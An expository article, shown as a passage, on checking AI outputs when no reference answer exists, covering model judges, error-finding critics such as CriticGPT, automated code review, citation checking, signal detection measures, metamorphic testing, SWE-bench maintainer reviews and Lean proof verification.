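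They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a judge can save at most half of the human labels. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A rule that approved everything would be right 90% of the time but wouldn't identify any of the wrong answers. A judge with 90% accuracy makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model.

In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its only mistakes are rejecting 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and ρ² is 0.44. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is only 0.20. As the model gets closer to perfect, the best-case ρ² approaches one half but never exceeds it. The full proof covers every combination of error rates and shows that none does better.

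In experiments on MMLU and on conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that judges usually saved less than half of the labels, except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is also higher when checking is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. But people usually most want to evaluate the newest models, and there may be no judge clearly better than those.

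Another approach estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to correct its average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in its estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs. This works only if the rates also hold for the outputs being evaluated. Error rates measured on the older models in the Remote Labor Index would have given a badly inflated result for GPT-5.5, so an evaluator needs some fresh human labels for each new model.

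None of these methods corrects an individual verdict. If the judge approves the garden-tool firm's market-entry plan, the firm may know that the judge is 13 points too generous on average, but it can't tell from that whether its own plan is bad.

### Testing a judge without any labels

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes the *No-Data Algorithm* for cases where nobody can supply even a small labelled sample. The algorithm tests whether a judge can apply a standard consistently. The judge labels an item, then produces a similar item that should get the same label. A verifier randomly chooses to check either that parts of the two items meet the same criteria or that their full rubric results match.

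In de Wynter's proof, a judge that lacks the right label has a one-in-four chance of passing a round, and so a 1-in-64 chance of passing three. These odds depend on how the judge cheats. If it could always prepare for one of the two challenges, it would have a one-in-two chance of passing a round and a one-in-eight chance of passing three.

The proof also assumes that each label follows from a known list of criteria and a fixed rule for combining them. A judge can pass by faithfully applying a bad rubric. For the market-entry plan, agreeing on such a list is most of the difficulty.

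De Wynter tried the test on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the verifier. With a suitable rubric, it passed the test on 86% to 88% of the items, and its labels matched native speakers' 76% of the time. With a rubric for a different task, it passed on just over 1%, and its labels were about as accurate as random guessing. The test clearly distinguished the suitable rubric from the unsuitable one, though de Wynter had used labelled examples to choose the prompts.

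A judge can pass this test and still give inaccurate labels. In another experiment, a simple decision program passed on every item, but only 62% of its labels were right on an accuracy test where guessing would get 50%. The passing test is better at exposing a judge that uses the wrong standard than at showing how often a judge is right.

UQ (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Because there is no answer key, the researchers built *validators*, which combine several checks by models. In one check, a model judges whether the answer is correct. In another, it looks for errors of fact or logic. In another, it guesses the question from the answer, and the guess is compared with the real question. The validators can repeat these checks and require a unanimous vote. The idea is that a model may recognise a good answer to a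 question it couldn't have answered itself.

Nie and colleagues tested the validators on difficult exam questions with known answers. The validators therefore depend on labels too, and on the assumption that they make similar mistakes on unsolved questions. In 2025 the best model's answers passed validation on 15% of the unsolved questions, and human reviewers confirmed that some of these answers were correct.

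Nie and colleagues use the validators to decide which answers people should read, which is sensible when right answers are rare and the validators are imperfect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are right, and a validator accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones. Experts then have to read only 116 answers instead of 1,000, but they can't treat the validator's approval as proof, because about five in six of the accepted answers are wrong.

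## Searching an output for errors

A critic that reports an error gives the user a specific passage to check, which a model judge's approval does not. If a critic reports that the budget in the garden-tool firm's market-entry plan includes a sales office, although the plan recommends a distributor, somebody at the firm can confirm this in a minute without knowing what a good plan looks like. One confirmed error of this size is enough reason to send the plan back.

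Finding no error is much weaker evidence than finding one, and its strength depends on the critic's recall. Suppose half of such plans contain a serious error, and a critic finds it 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 plans, the critic reports an error in 20, but 30 of the other 80 also contain one. A report of no errors therefore lowers the chance of a serious error only from 50% to 37.5%. If the critic found 90% of the errors, the chance would fall to about 9%.

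The wording of the request also matters. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 did badly at finding flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, and better when asked to look for errors. But a plain yes or no on whether a text contains errors is nearly useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three models found "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one model found them in almost all. The models may be right, since most long articles contain some mistake, but their answers don't help a reader decide which articles to distrust.

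A critic has to identify where an error is and explain what is wrong, and even then many of its reports may be worthless. When the internet company Cloudflare gave a model code changes and a simple request to find bugs, the model returned vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

### What a critic's reports are worth

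Suppose a document contains 1,000 factual claims and 50 of them are wrong. A sensitive critic with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate reports 40 of the wrong claims and 95 of the 950 correct ones. A cautious critic has 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Real errors reported | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive critic** | 40 | 95 | 30% | 89.5% |
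| **Cautious critic** | 25 | 9.5 on average | 72% | 96.6% |
| **Flagging nothing** | 0 | 0 | none | 95% |

Overall accuracy is the share of the 1,000 claims that the critic classifies correctly. The sensitive critic does worse on this measure than no critic, although it finds four fifths of the errors. Accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, and because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, the critic raises more false alarms than it finds errors.

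Precision depends on the base rate of errors as well as on the critic:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. If 300 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the sensitive critic reports 240 real errors and 70 false ones, and its precision is 77%. If a better model writes the document and only 10 claims are wrong, the critic reports 8 real errors and 99 false ones, for a precision of 7%. The user now has to check about 13 reports to find one real error. To keep its precision at 77%, the critic would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.24%.

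A critic that stays the same therefore becomes less useful as the models it checks improve. Critics improve too, but to maintain their precision, their false-alarm rate has to fall about as fast as the models' error rate.

The base rate also depends on what counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a census of AI-written clinical notes in which the share with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the standard. A critic could have high precision by the stricter standard but low precision for a doctor who cares only about mistakes that could harm a patient.

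### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and as the answers improved, raters found the remaining mistakes harder to spot. In 2024 it built a critic, CriticGPT, to help them review code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it during a review.
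2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractor rated the critiques, and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug.
4. OpenAI trained a *reward model* to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept them from planting bugs that were too obvious.

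For planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers exist. For natural bugs, which an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's code, their paper reports that raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the same figure as a preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT, so it is unclear which comparison the 63% refers to.

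CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. To control this, OpenAI used a search method that builds critiques one comment at a time. It forces the model to quote a passage of the code and samples four versions of what comes next. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the method picks the one with the highest value of

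reward score + L × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 3.0, and one with five comments has a score of 2.1 because some of them look doubtful. If L is 0.2, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 3.4 against 3.1. If L is 0.4, the long one ranks higher, with 4.1 against 3.8. A higher L therefore favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. OpenAI could change L without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues could not say which value was best for training, because testing this properly would have required repeating the whole ratings collection for each value.

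People could also filter the critic's reports. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

In another test, CriticGPT was run on answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it doesn't mean that 24% of all "flawless" answers were bad. Some of the lower ratings may also be mistakes, since OpenAI notes that invented problems sometimes misled its raters.

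CriticGPT was used on short pieces of code and on errors that a comment could mark in one place. The contradiction in the garden-tool firm's plan is harder to find because it is between two sections.

### Automated code review

By December 2025 OpenAI was automatically reviewing every code change proposed inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the reviewer can read the whole project and run code, whereas most earlier tools saw only the changed lines. Both abilities helped it find more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. When finding more bugs conflicted with avoiding false alarms, they chose precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want a report to have the highest possible value of

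P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the chance that the report is correct, S is the loss avoided by catching the error, V is the effort of checking the report and F is the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. The sensitive critic in the worked example has a precision of 30%, so its reports are worth checking if catching a real error would save more than about 46 minutes. The threshold for the cautious critic is 16 minutes. If only 1% of claims are wrong, the sensitive critic's threshold rises to more than three hours.

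Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough sign of precision. An author may ignore a correct comment about something unimportant, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing. The percentage also doesn't measure recall, since nobody records the bugs that both the reviewer and the author missed.

One way to measure recall is to test review systems on bugs that were found later. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced each of 174 bugs that developers had fixed to the code change that introduced it, and had nine review systems examine that change. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged this tool by its comments would probably be pleased with it, and would not know how many bugs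 it had missed.

The test may understate what the systems can do. Each change has only one known bug, so a correct report of a different bug counts as useful but not as a detection. Also, the best results came from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### Errors in published papers

Published papers are a hard test for error checking because expert reviewers have usually already read them and missed any errors that remain. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One model lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and a second removes false alarms from the list. People checked 316 of the remaining reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

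The checker had marked at least one mistake in each of those 60 papers as potentially serious, so its precision may be lower on cleaner papers. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. Reviewers considered 86 of them potentially serious, which is about 27% of the checker's reports. The checker's own labels help readers find these, since it had marked 62 of the 86 as serious.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). If it also finds 60% of mistakes that weren't planted, it missed about 175 of the roughly 438 in the 60 papers, or about three per paper.

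*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a critical error. OpenAI's o3 could report up to five problems per paper, and for 48.2% of the papers these included the error that the authors had acknowledged. Its precision was only about 30%, but that estimate came from two model judges with no human check. Using one judge alone would have given 37%, and using the other alone would have given 55%.

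Running a critic again can raise its recall, but it also gives a person more reports to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs produce about 100 reports, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that all ten miss the critical error.

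Their tool instead divides the paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones. It checks each section with the whole paper available, then merges the results and searches the web for signs of invented references. They tested it on 29 errors in equations and proofs, from papers that authors had later corrected or retracted. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors in a single request, and the tool found 26.

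Jayaram and colleagues don't report the tool's precision on those papers, but they surveyed authors who had used it before submitting to two conferences. More than 90% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, though only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Feedback with many false alarms can still be helpful if it catches one serious error in time. One team rewrote seven or eight pages after the tool found a bug they had missed for months. However, fewer than a fifth of the more than 4,700 submissions led to a survey response, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer.

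Another option is to combine different models. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system, using GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. If the six models had missed errors independently, together they would have found more than 99%, so they evidently tend to miss the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms the six models raised together.

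They also put a version of the system online, where users rejected comments most often because they were false alarms. Another 22% of the rejected comments were correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures may not represent the rest.

### Legal citations

In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A reader can catch such errors by looking up each case, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* applied the same idea to science.

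The 2026 audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It is harder to find a real case that doesn't support the statement it is cited for.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether 14 model set-ups could catch wrong citations. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and either replaced the case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. Each model saw the passage and the text of the cited page or case. The models caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs.

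When a citation pointed to the wrong page, that page still concerned the same dispute, and the models often accepted the shared topic as support. In one example, the passage quoted a rule about reading statements in context, while the cited page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a made-up sentence to the page.

The models also differed in how often they flagged citations as wrong. Suppose a court opinion has 100 citations and five give the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two of the five and flag four correct citations. GPT-4o would catch three and flag 33 correct ones.

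### Strictness and skill

GPT-4o finds more wrong pages than Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it better at recognising them, because a critic can raise its recall just by reporting more. Flagging every citation would give a recall of 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a critic's skill from its readiness to report. It treats the critic as giving each item a level of suspicion and reporting those above a threshold. A stricter critic has a lower threshold, so both its recall and its false-alarm rate are higher. A more skilled critic more reliably gives wrong items higher levels of suspicion than correct ones.

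The usual measure of skill is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A critic that guesses has a d′ of 0, however strict it is. The sensitive critic in the worked example has a d′ of 2.1 and the cautious one 2.3, so they differ mostly in strictness.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check that the cited page itself supports the statement. He concluded that it made them more sceptical overall but not more selective. The d′ values calculated from his results for court opinions only partly support that conclusion.

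| | Recall on wrong pages | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 59.2% | 11.9% | 1.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, stricter prompt** | 77.9% | 36.4% | 1.1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt** | 51.5% | 5.1% | 1.7 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 48.5% | 15.6% | 1.0 |
| **GPT-5.4 with reasoning** | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.4 |

Gemini became stricter and somewhat less skilled. Opus 4.6 caught many more wrong pages with hardly any more false alarms, which looks like a real gain in skill. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering improved both rates, so its skill must have increased, even if its threshold also changed.

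The threshold can also move unintentionally. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. In some runs, the model had already checked a different solution in the same conversation and then been asked to repair it. This lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with runs where the earlier exchange was the same length but about something else. The rate fell for all three models and all five wordings of the request.

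The models raised fewer false alarms but also found slightly fewer of the real errors, so the drop in false alarms alone does not show that they improved. Their threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change was statistically clear in 13. The change in d′, the measure of skill, was not clear in any. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that their test was half as sensitive to changes in skill as to changes in threshold, and most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, so a small gain is possible.

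The leniency probably helped in their test, because 41 of 50 false alarms they examined by hand were simply wrong, but it wouldn't help everywhere. For one of the models, the earlier repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 6.5 points and recall by 1.2 points, compared with no earlier exchange. Among 1,000 solutions, that means about 32 fewer false alarms and 6 more missed errors if half are wrong, but 6 or 7 fewer false alarms and 11 more missed errors if 900 are wrong.

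### Planted errors and natural ones

Measuring recall normally requires a list of all the errors in a document, which nobody has for a novel task. An evaluator can instead plant errors, for example by making 20 changes that are definitely wrong, and count how many the critic reports. If it finds 12, its recall on these errors is 60%. False alarms are harder to count, because the critic may be right when it reports an error in an unchanged passage.

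The result applies to natural errors only if they are about as hard to find as planted ones, and several studies suggest that they are harder. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. Its model-judge checks led it to withhold 70 to 90% of planted errors, depending on the kind of error. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model itself had produced. In the planting test, it also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so on real errors it may have done little better than withholding answers at random.

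The gap also appears in other kinds of text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same judge scored 0.939 on planted errors in clinical notes and 0.827 on errors that physicians had selected. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on errors from published corrections than on artificial ones, perhaps because the real ones required more background knowledge.

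A planted error often stands out because someone has changed one thing in a text that otherwise fits together, whereas a model that misunderstands a question tends to make a series of choices that agree with one another. Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and found that a model caught 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of passages with reversed meanings, though their sample was small. On large batches, the model caught 2.8% and invented absurdities of its own, including a "telepathic squirrel".

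Omissions are even harder to find. The best set-ups in the clinical-notes study found 25% to 37% of the deliberately omitted facts.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones if the evaluator selects for difficulty. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 plant 9,154 errors that undermined the main claims of papers, then discarded those that GPT-5 judged too easy or could find itself. After some technical checks, 468 were left. On a benchmark drawn from these and from errors planted by another model, the best critic found 39.1% with ten guesses per paper. Nguyen and colleagues' best system found 71.6% of their planted errors, but the two sets of errors were too different to tell from these figures which critic is better.

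McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs were harder for people to spot than their natural ones, partly because someone had already caught the natural ones. People have also already caught the errors documented in paper withdrawals, published corrections and software fixes. A critic's recall on known natural errors may therefore overestimate its recall on errors nobody has noticed, which are the ones a user most needs it to find.

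### Which mistake costs more

In the worked example, the sensitive critic finds 15 more real errors than the cautious critic but raises about 86 more false alarms. Each report takes 10 minutes to check and each false alarm wastes another 5, so the extra reports take about 24 hours, or 96 minutes for each additional error found. The sensitive critic is the better choice if finding one more error is worth more than 96 minutes of work. The earlier figure of 46 minutes was an average over all its reports, including those of the 25 errors that the cautious critic would also have found.

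A wrong drug dose or a citation that could get a lawyer penalised easily passes this test, but a misspelled comment in a programmer's private notebook doesn't, even if the error report is correct.

False alarms also do less harm when no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues let the automatic checks they use during training be oversensitive, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. But false alarms do more harm when another model automatically repairs whatever the critic reports, since the repair can make a correct passage wrong.

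High recall also helps little if people stop reading the reports. If false alarms lead a team to ignore the sensitive critic half the time, the team catches only 40% of the errors, fewer than it would with a cautious critic whose reports everyone reads.

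## Checks that need no reference answer

Some checks work without a reference answer because every correct output must have a certain property. An old example is checking addition with remainders. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 4,817 add up to 20, as do those of 2,396, so each number leaves 2 and their total must leave 4. The answer 7,213 passes because its digits add up to 13, which leaves 4. Someone who forgot to carry a 1 might write 7,113, whose digits add up to 12, which leaves 3. A person checking that answer can reject it without doing the addition.

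But 7,231 also passes, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum. This kind of check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, so in the terms of the oracle problem it is complete but not sound. A failure therefore proves that there is an error, while a pass is weaker evidence that the answer is right, as is a critic's report of no errors. If 20% of all answers are wrong and one in nine of those passes, a pass lowers the chance of an error from 20% to about 2.7%. If every mistake is a pair of swapped digits, all the wrong answers pass and the chance stays at 20%.

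### Substitution and constraints

Even when an equation is hard to solve, checking a solution by putting it back into the equation is usually easy. Suppose the garden-tool firm needs to receive 84 reais for each spade, and its distributor keeps 30% of the shop price. A model that adds 30% to 84 will recommend a price of 109.20. Taking 30% off that leaves 76.44, so the firm would fall 7.56 reais short. The right price is 120, because the distributor then keeps 36 and the firm gets 84.

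Substitution doesn't show whether the equation fits the situation. If a sales tax also comes out of the shop price, 120 still solves the equation but the firm gets too little. Substitution also doesn't show whether any solutions are missing. Someone who solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x gets 5, which passes the check, but misses the other solution, 0.

Longer documents contain many details that have to agree. Rent of 40,000 reais a month should appear as 480,000 in the annual budget, a total shouldn't add reais to dollars, and dates in different sections should be consistent. A short program can check the arithmetic, but it usually takes a reader to notice which dates need to be compared.

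These checks miss an error that the author carried through consistently. If a model invents a rent of 40,000, the annual figure and the total will both agree with it. A spreadsheet makes this more likely, because it recalculates every total from the wrong entry.

In mathematics, constraints are sometimes enough to judge a whole answer. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved research problems. Each mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a program that can verify a proposed solution. Greg Burnham says the bottleneck is coming up with problems, because each has to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and checkable by a program.

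### Changing the input

In 1998 the computer scientist T. Y. Chen proposed *metamorphic testing*, a way to test a program without knowing the right output for any single input. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For example, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so a tester can check that a sine program gives the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3 without knowing the sine of 1.3. Testers call the expected connection between the outputs a *metamorphic relation*.

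The same idea works on text. Suppose the garden-tool firm asks a model to summarise a distribution contract. The contract ends on 31 December if either side gives 90 days' notice, so the last day to give notice is 2 October. The firm can run two tests:

1. It reorders the clauses, corrects the cross-references and asks for a new summary. The facts in the summary should stay the same.
2. It changes the notice period in the original contract to 30 days and asks again. The summary should now give 30 days and a last day of 1 December, and nothing else should change.

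If the summary of the reordered contract omits the minimum order, the model may be overlooking clauses in certain positions. If the summary in the second test still contains "90 days", the model may be repeating what such contracts usually contain. If the summary has the new notice period but the old date of 2 October, the model read the clause correctly but didn't recalculate the date.

Neither test detects a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, all three summaries might state that the firm can sell through other distributors when the contract forbids it, or they might not mention other distributors at all. When two summaries disagree, the test shows that at least one is faulty but not which one.

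*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the largest study of this method on language models so far, found many faults but also many false alarms. It implemented 36 relations, such as "a paraphrased question should get the same answer", and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and for some relations in up to 80%. Of the 937 violations examined by hand, about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the software, reports that the share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70% by relation and task. The tests also exposed faults that ordinary tests with labelled answers had missed.

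Some false alarms happen because it is hard to change a text without changing its meaning. If the firm moves a clause that begins "subject to the previous paragraph" without correcting the reference, a different summary may be right. Other false alarms arise when software compares the outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) traces 31% of the false alarms in question answering to the measure of similarity between two answers.

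Repeating a failing test doesn't separate real faults from false alarms, so someone still has to read the outputs. When the researchers ran failing tests ten times, most failed again in at least six runs, but 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms recurred in all ten.

The three models are old, and newer ones probably violate fewer relations, which could make the remaining alarms less useful, as with a critic's reports. If the 937 violations are typical, 100 tests expose about 11 real faults and raise 7 false alarms. If the false alarms come from the tests themselves, a model with a tenth as many real faults would still trigger about 7 of them, and only about one alarm in seven would be real.

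### Running the code

Code is easier to check than a contract summary because a user can run it and see what it does. Sometimes an older program can supply the expected results. On MirrorCode, the benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program, the model gets the documentation and a working copy of the original. It can run the copy and its own version on any input and compare the outputs. A company rewriting an old payroll system could do the same, although the new system would then also have to reproduce the old one's mistakes.

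For new features and most bug fixes, programmers have to write tests instead. In March, METR (2026) published a study of whether code that passes such tests is good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three projects covered by SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

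The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were noisy or stricter than the original decisions. METR adjusted for this by dividing the acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Across the whole sample, including changes that failed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

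The adjustment may overstate how many of a model's changes are good. If maintainers accept 34% of the changes, METR's method estimates that 50% are good, which is correct if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, only about 41% are good.

Some rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which the tests weren't designed to catch. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, and better tests could have caught many of these failures. The results therefore reflect both incomplete tests and standards that are hard to write as tests.

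METR's results don't show that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models are much stronger. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works may fail them. METR checked 27 of the benchmark's tasks for this problem and found only one where the maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI had earlier found that many SWE-bench Verified tests rejected working solutions, but it had examined tasks that models often failed, where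 such tests are likely to be more common.

### Proof checkers

In Lean, the formal proof language, a small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules and any extra assumptions the author declared. This holds whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and even if nobody understands it.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much reading this can save. A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the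 Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, producing about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

The work exposed problems in the published articles that experts had not fixed in decades of reading them. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and proved it a different way.

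The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it has no valid proof.

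A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous than a false one, because it can be proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) reaches a maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If someone swaps two phrases in the formal version, it requires only that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. This is always true, because every point can be matched with itself. It is like proving that for every person there is someone at least as tall, instead of proving that one person is at least as tall as everybody else. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think it proved much more.

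Axiom's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. According to the Xena post, its writer had not, as of 12 November, met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. If the code defined one sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The proof gives less protection against a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered extra groups, the theorem would become easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, though not the proof, which is more than 7,000 times as long.

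People also have to check that the code covers the result they care about. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, comes with Lean code for only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the full result, but a reader who saw Lean files next to the paper could easily assume it did.

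Someone must also run the check. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author refused to vouch for the work until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

Faulty statements are common even in collections used to test models. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 398 defects that a program could confirm, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions, from which a model can prove anything. The same problem can appear in several versions, so the count isn't an error rate. Other faults came from Lean's conventions that 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0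 = 0. The paper also describes a software bug, since fixed, that let at least three invalid proofs by one model count as successes.

Another model can look for mistakes in a formal statement, but it may misread the original in the same way as the model that wrote the statement. For this reason, *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole textbooks into Lean, relies on a human expert to decide whether each theorem matches its source. The expert's audit led to no changes in the textbook statements, which suggests that models can already translate well when the original is clear. The market-entry plan has no original to translate, because nobody has written down exactly what a good plan must achieve.

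### Tracing claims to sources

A research report has no kernel, but it usually cites sources that a reader can open. A person or a program can check them as follows:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Open the source cited for each claim.
3. Check that the source is about the same subject.
4. Check that it supports the claim, including any numbers and limits.

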